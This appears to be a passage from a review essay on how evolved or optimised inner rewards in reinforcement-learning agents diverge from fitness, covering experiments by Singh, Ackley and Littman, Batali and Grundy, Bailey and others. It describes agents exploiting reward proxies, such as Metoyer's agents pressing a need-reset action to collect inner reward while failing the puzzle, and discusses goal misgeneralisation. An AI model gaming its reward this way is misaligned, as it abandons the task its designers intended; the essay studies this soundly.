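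If Sims had put his best tower through his repaired trial without further selection, it would probably have lain on the ground and scored zero, which would have been a capability failure. Nilsen's garden agents are better candidates for a test of goals because they can steer. Someone could disconnect the square that makes the plants look watered and see whether the agents still go there without further selection. But each trial began with the agent and the square in the same places, so the agents may have evolved only a fixed route.

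One case in the catalogue comes closer to a goal that generalises wrongly. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn within their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. They randomised which objects were edible in each generation so evolution could not build in the answer. Some networks did very well even though they had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could use its last reward to choose correctly whether to eat the next object, whatever that object was.

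Lehman and colleagues classify this as a case of a misspecified fitness function, but every score the networks received was correct. The problem was the order of the objects, which made alternation a perfect proxy for edibility, much as the lamp was a proxy for the charger. Presenting the objects in random order solved it. If the researchers had instead frozen the old networks and tested them on a random order, a rule that ignored the object would have been right about half the time. This would have been a capability failure rather than competent pursuit of the wrong goal, because the networks had never evolved the ability to tell food from poison.

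## Why evolved rewards can differ from fitness

Sims's falling towers and Nilsen's tampering agents came from fitness measures that left something out. But an inner reward can differ from fitness even when the fitness measure is exactly right. Selection acts on what a learning agent achieves over its whole life, so it can favour rewards other than fitness if they help the agent achieve more. This may happen when an agent learns slowly or forgets where it has been.

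### The optimal reward function

Singh and colleagues turned this idea into a definition in 2009 and developed it further in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). For a given learning agent, the optimal reward function is the one with which that agent achieves the highest fitness on average. In two steps, the definition is

*J*(*r*) = 𝔼[*F*(*h*)], with *E* ∼ *P* and *h* ∼ ⟨*A*(*r*), *E*⟩

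*r*⋆ = arg max *J*(*r*) over all *r* in *R*

*A* is the agent, including its senses and its way of learning, but without a reward function. *R* is the set of reward functions it could have, and *r* is one of them. *P* is a probability distribution over environments, and *E* is one environment drawn from it. When the agent with reward *r* lives in *E*, it produces a history *h*, the full record of what it observed and did. ⟨*A*(*r*), *E*⟩ is the random process that generates these histories. *F*(*h*) is the agent's fitness given history *h*, 𝔼 is the average over environments and histories, and "arg max" means the reward function with the highest average fitness.

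The definition contains one search inside another. During its life, the agent searches for behaviour that increases *r*. Across many lives, evolution (or a researcher) searches for the *r* that leads such agents to high fitness. For example, a cart rewarded for brightness learns to find bright places, while selection determines whether brightness is the reward.

Singh and colleagues require *R* to include the fitness-based reward, which the agent receives exactly when its fitness rises. Since *r*⋆ is by definition the best function in *R*, it can never do worse than the fitness-based reward, and experiments need to measure how large the difference gets. This guarantee covers only the average over *P*, for one kind of agent with one length of life. *r*⋆ can do much worse than the fitness-based reward in a single unusual environment, or in one that *P* leaves out.

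### The boxes experiment

Singh and colleagues tested how large the difference can be in a 6 × 6 grid, with barriers that divide it into four connected 3 × 3 areas. Two boxes stand in two of the four corners, which gives six possible layouts. The layout varies between lifetimes but stays fixed within each one. The agent can move, open a box or eat. When the agent opens a box, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open. Any food inside escapes once the box is fully open, so the agent has to eat immediately after opening it. An open box closes with probability 0.1 on each step. Each meal adds one to the agent's fitness and satiates it for one step, after which it is hungry until it eats again.

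The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much future reward will follow from action *a* in situation *s*. After each step it updates one entry:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *b*)]

Here α is the learning rate, *s*′ is the situation the agent reaches, and the maximum is taken over the actions *b* available there. The discount factor γ, 0.99 in this experiment, makes later rewards count for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. Over many repetitions, the value of a meal spreads backwards to opening a box, and then to the steps leading to it.

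The candidate reward functions could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes, but not on its location. The researchers tried about 54,000 of them, with values between −1 and 1, under two conditions. In the constant condition, a life lasted 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the step condition, a life lasted 20,000 steps and food appeared only in the second half. The best rewards they found were:

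| Situation | Constant: best reward | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best reward | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
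| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

A fitness-based reward can depend only on whether the agent is hungry or satiated. The best reward in the step condition also depends on whether a box is half-open. A hungry agent normally receives −0.05 per step, but it receives −0.01 on the step when a box is half-open, so opening a box raises its reward by 0.04 whether or not the box contains food. For the first 10,000 steps, nothing else the agent does affects its reward. It runs back and forth opening the boxes, which looks like play, and so has already learned how to reach them when food appears.

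The fitness-based reward gives −0.01 at every step of the foodless half, so the agent has no reason to prefer the boxes to an empty corner. It has to learn the connection between boxes and food after step 10,000. In Singh and colleagues' fitness curves, agents with the best reward ate at a nearly constant rate from the moment food appeared, while those with the fitness-based reward started slowly and sped up.

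Opening boxes also earns a reward in the constant condition, where food is available from the start. A reward that arrives one step before the meal probably speeds up learning, which matters in a life of 10,000 steps. The higher reward for being satiated with both boxes open encourages the agent to use both. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer, so alternating produces more meals than waiting. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box.

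The reward for opening has to be the right size. Some of the 54,000 candidates made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents ate less. The same group had found a similar balance in an earlier experiment with water, where agents could not eat while thirsty but drinking added nothing to fitness. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04 per step. Other reward functions made agents drink so much that they had too little time to eat.

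### Foraging for a hidden worm

The second experiment in the 2010 paper used a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two, chosen at random. The agent cannot see a worm until it is standing on the worm's square. It builds a model of its world by counting how often each action led to each result, and plans with that model at every step. The model treats the current observation as complete, so it ignores which corridors the agent has just checked.

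Singh and colleagues searched for a reward with two parts:

*r* = β₁ × (1 if satiated, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/*c*)

*c* is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. An action it took on the previous step earns nothing from the second part, and one it has not taken for ten steps earns 0.9 × β₂. The researchers averaged the results over 200 sampled environments, with lives of 10,000 steps:

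| Reward | β₁ (food) | β₂ (novelty) | Worms eaten per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Rewarding the agent only for food was far worse than giving it no reward. Once the agent has eaten somewhere, its faulty model predicts more food in the same place, so it gets stuck there. The novelty reward keeps it moving from corridor to corridor, even though its model is no more accurate.

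Very little of the best agent's inner reward comes from food. Its 409 meals give it about 60 units over its life, while the novelty term (1 − 1/*c*) would add nearly 5,000 even if it averaged only 0.5. Eating still has to give some reward, because otherwise the agent would walk over the worm without eating it.

### How the best reward depends on the agent's limits

The novelty reward works because the agent has a poor memory. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) repeated the hidden-worm task and added an agent that tracks which corridors it has checked. That agent ate 0.115 worms per step. The forgetful agent ate almost none with the food reward and 0.075 with the best novelty reward, so the novelty reward made up for about two thirds of the loss from poor memory.

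They also varied how far ahead the agent could plan, this time with the worm visible. In this grid, an agent needs to look at most eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. With a planning depth of zero, it acts at random whatever its reward, and at eight or more, the food reward already produces the best possible behaviour. Between those depths, a reward for novelty helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning, because an agent that cannot plan far enough ahead to reach the worm can still explore until it gets close.

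A short life also limits an agent. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple reward for food would be enough if an agent lived long enough in an unchanging world and had a learning method sure to find the best behaviour. They cite a similar argument by Samuelson and Swinkels that a person who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by caring only about the number of descendants. People who lack that understanding do better if they also care about food and sex. Sorg and colleagues likewise conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from an inner reward that differs from the designer's goal. Their planning experiment is consistent with this, but they did not prove it.

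A reward that compensates for an agent's limits may serve it poorly once it becomes more capable. In the best reward for the hidden-worm task, an action the agent has not taken for ten steps earns 0.89, while a meal earns 0.147. If that agent suddenly became able to see the worm, its inner reward would still favour touring the corridors. Sorg and colleagues searched for a new reward at each planning depth, so they did not test what happens when an agent outgrows a limit but keeps the reward that compensated for it.

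One objection to these experiments is that the researchers built worlds in which unusual rewards were bound to help. This is partly justified. Singh and colleagues chose the boxes' closing probability so that alternating between boxes would be a good strategy, and they included novelty among the possible rewards because they expected it to be useful. For this reason, Sorg and colleagues added a standard problem that others had designed, in which an agent must swing a two-jointed arm until its tip rises above a line, in as few steps as possible. Rewarding the height of the tip worked better than simply penalising each step at all but the coarsest setting of the agent's value estimates. This gives some support for the general effect, though the researchers again supplied the useful feature, height, themselves.

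### A world where the boxes are always empty

A reward that differs from fitness does no harm as long as the environment stays the same. Suppose, though, that we move an agent with the best step-condition reward to a world where boxes never hold food. Singh and colleagues did not run this test, so what follows is an inference from their reward values.

If there is no food, an agent that ignores the boxes receives −0.05 per step, or −0.50 over ten steps. One that opens a box every ten steps receives −0.46. Opening empty boxes is therefore the most rewarding thing an agent can do, and more learning will make it better at it. The first half of the step condition also had no food, and the agents there kept opening boxes.

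An agent with a fitness-based reward would gradually lose the habit of opening boxes once they were empty, even if it had grown up with full boxes and opened them just as eagerly. It too would open some empty boxes at first, but each opening would now give a reward of −0.01, like any other hungry step. This agent learned to value opening boxes because it led to food, so it can unlearn that value, whereas the other agent's is inborn.

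In a world with no food, opening boxes doesn't reduce fitness because there is no fitness to gain. It does reduce fitness if food grows somewhere else, such as on a bush. The published reward function has no value for being satiated with both boxes closed, since that situation could never arise. If we assume the value is 0.3, the same as for being satiated with one box open, a meal gives 0.35 more reward than an ordinary hungry step, nearly nine times the gain from opening a box.

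Opening a box every ten steps gains the agent an average reward of 0.004 per step. If a meal from the bush takes more than 0.35/0.004 ≈ 88 steps, empty boxes are more rewarding than food. The agent also discounts later rewards, which lowers the threshold to about 65 steps. It would learn to forage and lose little if the bush were closer, but with a more distant bush it could spend its life at the boxes even though it is able to walk to the bush and eat. That would be goal misgeneralisation, because the fitness scores that selected its reward were all correct.

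### Whether evolution finds such rewards

Singh and colleagues tried nearly every reward function in a coarse grid. Real evolution makes small changes to what already exists, so it may never reach the best reward. Their definition of the best reward deliberately doesn't specify how to search for it, so their experiments show which rewards selection would favour if they arose. Other work has to show that they do arise.

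In *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya evolved extra rewards together with settings such as the learning rate. Elfwing (2007) reports in his doctoral thesis that this helped agents find their first solutions sooner and settle on robust behaviour faster. But the search covered only potential-based shaping rewards, which cannot change what the best behaviour is. Such a reward assigns every situation *s* a potential Φ(*s*) and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the agent's reward when it moves from *s* to *s*′. An agent might gain reward by opening a box, but it would lose that gain when the box closed, so a shaping reward cannot keep it opening empty boxes for ever. Elfwing's results are evidence that evolution can find rewards that speed up learning, but his method ruled out the lasting differences from fitness that Singh and colleagues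 found.

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, allowed such differences. He used genetic programming, which evolves small computer programs, to search for reward functions in the world where thirsty agents cannot eat. When the programs had access to hunger and thirst, evolution found a better reward than the earlier near-exhaustive search, because the evolutionary search was not restricted to a coarse set of values. Access to the agent's coordinates improved the reward slightly further. Adding up to four random numbers as useless inputs slowed the search only a little.

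In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010), Niekum, Barto and Spector identified three settings where such searches should be most useful: varied environments, environments that change over time, and short lives. Most animals face all three. These experiments still used a program to score every candidate on fitness. Natural selection has no such program, and neither did the artificial ecology in which Ackley and Littman (1991) evolved inherited evaluation networks.

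### How well evolved and learned rewards transfer

The first evidence that such rewards can work in a new world came from Sorg and colleagues. They gave agents a reward that penalises being in places where their own predictions keep failing, and tuned it separately for two grids. One had a dark room in which agents could not tell two squares apart, and the other had a fan that blew them away from the food. Then they swapped the rewards:

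| Reward | Worms per step, dark room | Worms per step, fan |
|---|---|---|
| Food only | 0.014 | 0.034 |
| Tuned for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.078 |
| Tuned for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.081 |
| Best possible | 0.090 | 0.083 |

Each reward worked almost as well in the other grid as in its own. But the two grids pose the same problem, since in both the agent does best by walking around a spot it cannot model.

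*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) describes reward functions learned over many lifetimes by following gradients instead of by evolution. The learned rewards carried over to other kinds of agents and to environments with changed dynamics. The paper contrasts these rewards, which capture what to achieve, with transferred policies, which capture how to act. A reward that compensates for one agent's limits can also help agents that learn in different ways, because they can share a limit, such as not knowing at birth where anything is.

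In many recent searches, a language model writes the candidate rewards. *R²E* (2026), for example, trains an agent on each candidate and keeps a pool of the five best. Rewards found this way can depend on the conditions of the search. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that on some tasks, including one with a simulated quadcopter, its search found rewards that performed very well by exploiting those conditions but could generalise poorly.

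*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) describes a system in which language models write reward programs and no outside fitness measure ranks them. A reward survives if the policy trained on it earns more of that reward than any other policy in the population, and more than random behaviour does. The researchers then froze the evolved policies and trained controllers to switch among them on ten card tasks not used during evolution. After 10,000 episodes of training, these controllers did better than policies trained from scratch for 20,000. The controllers reused the evolved behaviours, so the result leaves open how well the rewards themselves would transfer.

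The most direct test is in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026). Its agents solve small grid puzzles with keys and doors. They receive a reward for solving the puzzle plus an inner reward based on four needs, which they satisfy by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and toggling a door or box. Each need *h* starts at 0.5 and has a weight *w*, and the agent earns inner reward whenever the sum of *wh*² falls. The search sets each need's weight, how far one event reduces it, and how fast it grows back.

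Metoyer compared random search with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards the better ones. Each method tried 120 candidates on two training puzzles. The scores below are average success rates over the whole of training, for 20 runs each:

| Reward added to the puzzle reward | DoorKey (training) | UnlockPickup (training) | KeyCorridor (new) |
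|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Best from CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Best from random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Designed by hand | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

Both searches found rewards that helped on all three puzzles. Metoyer found no reliable difference between the two searches on the training puzzles, which suggests that good rewards were common in this small space. All three CMA-ES finalists scored lower than they had during the search when Metoyer retrained agents on them with new random seeds, and the top one fell from 0.707 to 0.587. A real search can pick a reward partly because it scored well by luck, so the guarantee that *r*⋆ never does worse than the fitness-based reward does not necessarily hold for the reward a search returns.

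On the new puzzle, KeyCorridor, the reward from CMA-ES beat the one from random search, but the hand-designed reward did better than either. The hand-designed reward still rewarded exploration there, but the only pickup it counted was the key and the only door it counted was the locked one. The CMA-ES reward counts only the first toggle of each episode. This suits a puzzle with one door, but KeyCorridor has several, and Metoyer suspects that agents collect this reward at the wrong one. The experiment did not record door events, so this explanation remains untested.

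Metoyer also trained new agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES reward and an extra action that sets all four needs to zero. Using this action on the first step earns 0.64, the most inner reward an episode can yield, and the agents collected 0.637 per episode. The average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that other agents achieved with no inner reward. Without the extra action, agents could earn inner reward only by seeing new views and by handling objects and doors, which probably also brought them closer to a solution.

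Late in training, these agents pressed the reset button on 7.9 per cent of steps, less often than an agent choosing among the seven actions at random, so they were not single-mindedly pressing it. Their behaviour stayed close to random, and they failed to earn the puzzle reward, which was still available. The inner reward had stopped guiding them towards the solution, but they did not competently pursue anything else, so much of the damage looks like a capability failure.

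## Inherited goals in evolving populations

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman built an artificial ecology, which they described in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992). Unlike most of the reward searches above, it had no program to score the candidates. Birth and death rates followed from what the agents did, rather than being set in advance. An inherited reward could spread only if the agents that carried it survived and bred.

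### Two inherited networks

Each agent inherits two small neural networks. The evaluation network turns what the agent senses into one number, a rating of how good the situation is, and it never changes during the agent's life. The action network turns the same senses into a move, and it does change. An agent inherits only the starting weights of its action network, and it does not pass on what it learns. At every time step:

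1. The evaluation network rates the current situation.
2. The program compares this rating with the one from the step before. A rise counts as reward and a fall as punishment.
3. The action network's weights change, so that the last move becomes more likely in that situation after a reward and less likely after a punishment.
4. The altered action network picks the next move.

The inner reward is therefore a change in the rating. Elfwing's shaping rewards had a similar form, but they were added to an ordinary reward. Here there is no other reward, so the evaluation network alone determines what an agent learns to seek.

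In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt this world and published its settings. Agents share a 100 × 100 grid with plants, carnivores, walls, and trees they can hide in. A move uses 0.3 units of energy out of a maximum of 100, so an agent that keeps moving and never eats starves within about 333 steps. A plant restores up to 100 units. An agent needs 60 units to reproduce, and reproducing uses 50.

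In the rebuilt version, an agent sees up to four squares in each direction. A plant on the next square registers as 1, and one four squares away as 0.5. Suppose an evaluation network multiplies this signal by 0.6 (an invented weight). A plant three squares to the north adds 0.40 to the rating, and after one step north it adds 0.50. Because the rating rises, the agent becomes more likely to approach plants. If the weight were −0.6, the same step would lower the rating, and the agent would learn to avoid food. Nothing inside the agent can correct this, so such a network disappears from the population only because its carriers starve.

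A plant also vanishes when the agent eats it, which removes its contribution to the rating. A good evaluation network therefore has to give weight to energy as well as to the sight of food. Ackley and Littman's agents could sense their own energy and health directly.

### Learning alone, evolution alone and both

Ackley and Littman compared populations by how long they lasted before dying out. Those that both learned and evolved lasted longest, those that only learned came close behind, and those that only evolved did far worse. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo point out that the original paper gave no confidence intervals or statistical tests and left out settings such as the learning rate. Their rebuilt version provides firmer numbers, though with their own settings and a limit of 2,000 steps per trial. They ran 4,000 trials of each kind, and counted a population as surviving until its last agent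 died:

| Agents | Mean survival (steps) | Trials still alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Neither (fixed weights) | 905 | 3.3% |
| Random moves | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

The standard errors are between 5 and 8 steps, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random, which the paper does not explain. Selection needs many generations to have much effect, and most of these populations died out before they could have had many.

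Learning helped even agents that did not evolve. Without inheritance, a newborn's evaluation network is presumably random, so it is about equally likely to rate food as good or bad. But agents that happen to rate food as good can learn to find it, and they may keep a population going for a while.

The choice of controller mattered more than the addition of evolution. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules, agents that only learned survived for 1,149 steps on average, longer than neural agents that both learned and evolved. Rule-based agents that did both survived for 1,277. This experiment can't show how learning and evolution interact over long periods, though, and the original experiment's best-known effects appeared over millions of steps.

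### From learned behaviour to instinct

Ackley and Littman studied the history of one long-lived population in detail and attributed its longevity partly to the Baldwin effect. In this process, behaviour that animals first learn becomes inborn over many generations, although no animal passes on what it learned. James Mark Baldwin proposed the effect in 1896.

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, used a simple simulation to show why this can happen. In a simplified version, an animal's brain has ten switches, and only one combination of settings, the correct one, helps it survive. Without learning, an animal with nine correct switches does no better than one with none, so selection cannot favour partial progress. If animals can try random settings for any switches their genes leave open, an animal with all ten open needs 1,024 tries on average. With one switch correctly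 fixed at birth it needs 512, and with five it needs 32. Each correct inborn switch halves the search, so selection now favours it.

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that Hinton and Nowlan's program itself signalled when the animals had found the answer. A real animal needs some way to recognise this itself. In Ackley and Littman's world, the evaluation network does this, and it has to evolve along with the behaviour.

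Ackley and Littman tracked the genes for approaching food in both networks. Early on, the evaluation genes, which made being near food good, hardly varied between agents, while the genes for the action network's starting weights varied more. Later the pattern reversed. Mutation keeps altering genes, so a gene that stays the same across a population is probably one where selection removes the variants. This suggests that early agents depended on an inherited liking for food because they had to learn to approach it, while their descendants approached it from birth and so depended less on the liking.

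Genes can also be uniform because all living agents descend from one recent ancestor. But the agents carried both sets of genes, so shared ancestry does not easily explain why one set became more uniform while the other became less so. A bigger limitation is that this is the history of one population, so it doesn't show how often the sequence occurs or how much it contributed to survival.

Learned skills do not always become inborn. Downing's *Heterochronous Neural Baldwinism* lists two conditions that favour this change: the environment must stay fairly stable across generations, and learning must have a drawback. For example, a newborn that has to discover that plants are food loses energy while it learns. If learning is quick and reliable, being born with the skill gives little advantage. Morgan and colleagues (2020) cite theoretical work showing that the ability to learn speeds up the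 appearance of a useful trait but then slows its genetic fixation.

### How good instincts can hide a bad goal

Ackley and Littman attribute the extinction of the same population partly to what they call shielding, in which one inherited component does its job so well that selection no longer corrects faults in another. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, who used ChatGPT to draft their paper, summarise this as a well-adapted action network protecting a poorly adapted "learning network" from selection. The phrase is confusing because the action network is the one that learns, starting from inherited behaviour. The protected component must be the evaluation network, which encodes the inherited goal and supplies the signal for learning. The gene histories fit this interpretation, since the evaluation genes became more varied once the action genes had settled.

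It may not be obvious why a faulty evaluation network does so little harm, since it trains the agent throughout its life. Part of the answer may be that strong instincts take a long time to unlearn. In the learning rule that Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo give for their rule-based agents, a punishment changes the tendency behind a move in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of making that move. Suppose a single number *z* controls whether an agent approaches food, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), and each punishment lowers *z* by α(1 − *p*). The number of punishments that brings *p* down to one half is then roughly

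*N* ≈ (*z*₀ + e^*z*₀ − 1)/α

where *z*₀ is the inborn value. The rebuilt world uses α = 0.05. An agent born with a 60 per cent chance of approaching food needs about 18 punishments to reach 50 per cent, while one born with a 99 per cent chance needs about 2,050. The learning rule can repeat a punishment up to 20 times for a single move, but that still leaves at least a hundred moves towards food. The agent could eat well and have several offspring in that time, all of which would inherit the faulty evaluation network along with the good instinct.

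The population also loses a safeguard. When the evaluation network is sound, an agent born with a damaged instinct, or with one that no longer works because the environment has changed, can still learn to approach food. Once the evaluation genes have decayed, learning makes the problem worse. Shielding could plausibly lead to extinction in this way, with few signs beforehand, because the agents would go on behaving well while their inherited goals decayed.

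Learning can also hide bad instincts, as it did in experiments by Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008). It kept poorly adapted agents alive in a world where populations that only evolved died out. Learning also worked against evolution unless the researchers gave the agents a specific reward for mating. Without that reward, an agent may do well for itself but leave no offspring, like the cart that charged efficiently but met no others.

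### Motivation without a health gauge

Ackley and Littman made the evaluation network's task fairly easy by letting agents sense their own health and energy, which largely determined which agents died and which reproduced. Batali and Grundy wanted to know whether agents could evolve a good evaluation when nothing they sensed was so obviously connected to fitness. They used the term "motivation system" for whatever mechanism evaluates how an animal's actions affect its fitness.

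They argue that at least part of such a system has to be inborn. If an animal learns what to value, another evaluation must guide that learning. This chain of evaluations has to end with one that the animal did not learn.

Batali and Grundy removed food, predators and space from their worlds. A world has sixteen states, numbered 0 to 15, and four actions, numbered 0 to 3. The agent senses the state number in binary, so state 7 appears as 0111. Each action leads to a new state, and each state adds to or subtracts from fitness:

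| World | State after action *a* in state *e* | Fitness of a state | Action difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | *e* with one binary digit flipped; *a* determines which | +1 for two 1s, −1 for three or four, otherwise 0 | 0.84 |
| Small-world | *e* + ((*e* + *a*) mod 3) + 1 | +1 if *e* mod 4 is 0, −1 if it is 1, otherwise 0 | 1.03 |
| Mod-inc | *e* + *a* | (*e* mod 3) − 1 | 1.30 |

Here "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3, and state numbers return to 0 after 15. Action difficulty measures how much the choice of action matters. A state's score is the square root of the average squared difference in fitness between the results of each pair of actions, and the world's score is the average over its sixteen states. In state 0111 of count-flip, for example, three actions lead to a state worth +1 and one leads to 1111, which is worth −1, so the state scores 1.41.

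Two other measures describe how hard it is to generalise about a world: how sharply fitness differs between states with similar binary numbers, and how much the results of different actions differ. Count-flip and mod-inc are about equally hard on both measures, and small-world is easier. But in small-world the two patterns repeat at different intervals, which makes the best action harder to work out than either pattern alone would suggest.

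Each agent consisted of one or more three-layer neural networks. In some designs all behaviour was inborn, and in others agents also learned during their lives. A motivation system can guide learning by rating the results of actions, or it can help choose actions by rating the results the agent expects. Agents that made predictions predicted only the immediate future.

In some of the worlds, learning populations did better than those with only inborn behaviour, and their inborn behaviour improved over the generations, as Baldwin had suggested. In others this did not happen, and the outcome depended heavily on the world and the design of the agent. Where a motivation system evolved successfully, it rated the effects of actions on fitness fairly accurately.

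Even the successful systems were systematically distorted, and Batali and Grundy found that the distortions often made good behaviour more likely. Some distortions exploited regularities in the world, some made its important features easier to learn, and others encoded a good strategy. Singh and colleagues found something similar when they searched for optimal rewards, but here the distortions arose through evolution. Batali and Grundy also cite an earlier simulation by Nolfi and Parisi in which agents evolved internal "auto-teaching" nodes, whose signals were hard to predict but useful for learning.

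Count-flip shows how a large distortion can survive selection. A well-adapted agent moves back and forth between states with one 1 and states with two, which is the best it can do because every action flips a digit. It needs to rate two 1s above none and one 1 above three, but the exact ratings don't matter. It never comes within one step of 1111, so if its motivation system rated that state at +2, higher than the correct rating for any state, the error would do it no harm. But if something moved the agent to a state with three 1s, it would go to 1111, the worst choice available. An evaluation can therefore be accurate in the states agents usually visit and badly wrong elsewhere, and selection will not correct it until conditions change.

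### Rewards that parents revise

Ackley and Littman's evaluation networks changed only through inheritance and selection. In Bailey's *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), experience changes the inherited reward directly. Bailey's simulated creatures, called Ents, live on a 20-by-20-metre surface with gravity and collisions. They eat plant-like producers, which turn light into biomass, as well as one another and processed food. Everything an Ent does uses energy, and it can die of starvation, collisions or predation. The Ents learn their behaviour collectively by reinforcement learning.

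An Ent's reward has several components, each weighted by a coefficient. The Ent inherits these coefficients from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward each component will bring over time. When it becomes a parent, it passes on both the coefficients and the expectations, revised in light of its own experience. The expectations it inherited reflect its mother's life and provide a baseline for judging its own experience. Bailey calls this Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation, or RULE.

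He tested it by giving the population challenges that called for large changes in behaviour. The Ents gave up a behaviour that was rewarded at first but turned out to be harmful, and did more of a beneficial one. They also responded appropriately to new kinds of object added to their world. No outside program adjusted the rewards or scored the Ents on survival. Bailey points out that an agent with a fixed reward can find new ways to meet its objective, but that objective stays the same.

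Bailey attributes these adjustments to the revised rewards. But the Ents' other inherited traits were evolving too, including which foods they could digest. And since he did not freeze the population before changing its world, the results can't show what the old rewards would have led the Ents to do.

This inheritance is Lamarckian, not Darwinian. A revision based on a parent's experience can move directly in a useful direction, which a random mutation does only by luck. Bailey's results are therefore weak evidence about what selection alone can produce. Bailey designed the revision rule, which partly replaces the selection that Ackley and Littman relied on. Batali and Grundy's chain of evaluations also remains, but it now ends in a rule for revising rewards, which the Ents did not learn.

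Lamarckian inheritance can also be a disadvantage. Mclean (2001), in *Design, Evaluation and Comparison of Evolution and Reinforcement Learning Models*, compared Lamarckian agents, which inherited what their parents had learned, with Darwinian agents, which inherited only evolved starting points and learned afresh. He kept the fitness consequences of actions constant in one condition and switched them every 25, 7 or 1 generations in the others. The Lamarckian agents did best in the stable world, but the Darwinian agents coped better with instability. If good and bad consequences swap every generation, what a parent has just learned is wrong for its offspring. Under Darwinian inheritance, genes can encode what stays true over many generations, and each agent can learn the rest.

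Mclean's result does not apply directly to the Ents, because his agents inherited learned behaviour, whereas the Ents inherit revised rewards. An Ent with an outdated reward could still learn new behaviour, but it would learn to pursue the outdated reward.

### How fast an inherited goal can change

Only Bailey deliberately changed the conditions to test whether inherited rewards would change in response. In the other two experiments, the speed of change has to be inferred from how inheritance works.

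| Experiment | How the inherited goal changes | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Ackley and Littman | Mutation and selection, over many generations | Good instincts hide faults in the evaluation network |
| Batali and Grundy | Mutation and selection, over many generations | Fitness is hard to predict from the senses, and errors about rarely visited states go uncorrected |
| Bailey | Parents revise rewards before passing them on | Each revision reaches only the next generation, and depends on what the parent experienced |

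A simple calculation shows how much shielding can slow Darwinian change. Suppose conditions change, one agent in a hundred already carries a better evaluation network, and its carriers leave 10 per cent more offspring than the rest. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so carriers make up half the population after about 48 generations. If good instincts reduce the advantage to 1 per cent, it takes about 460 generations. If no agent carries a better network yet, the right mutation must occur first.

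The faulty goal can persist indefinitely if the instinct that hides it still works in the new world. If the instinct fails, agents with a bad evaluation network start to die and selection against it becomes strong, but the population may by then be too small to recover.

Revision by parents can be much faster. Suppose each Ent moves a coefficient a tenth of the way (an invented figure) towards the value that suits the new conditions. Half the gap then closes in seven generations, in every family line at once and without a lucky mutation.

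But a revision can only draw on what happened to a parent before it bred. If a rewarded behaviour causes harm late in life, offspring born before then inherit the reward without any correction for that harm. RULE also adjusts rewards only for actions the Ents can already perform. Bailey acknowledges that a complete method would need a way to discover new actions and reward them.

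## Behaviour that arises when agents have no reward signal

Ackley and Littman's agents inherited a network that rated their situation, and they learned from its ratings. Simpler agents have no such network, receive no reward and do not learn. Their controllers stay the same from birth to death, so any appearance of purpose in their behaviour must come from selection.

Suppose a population with random controllers lives near the sea and needs water. A few agents happen to have connections that turn them towards the sea when their water runs low. They live longer and leave more copies, and mutation makes some of the copies turn more reliably. After many generations, almost every thirsty agent heads for the sea from wherever it stands. Reaching water is then a behavioural goal, although no signal inside the agent marked water as good. Agents that walked the wrong way died, whereas a learning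 agent would have received less reward for doing so.

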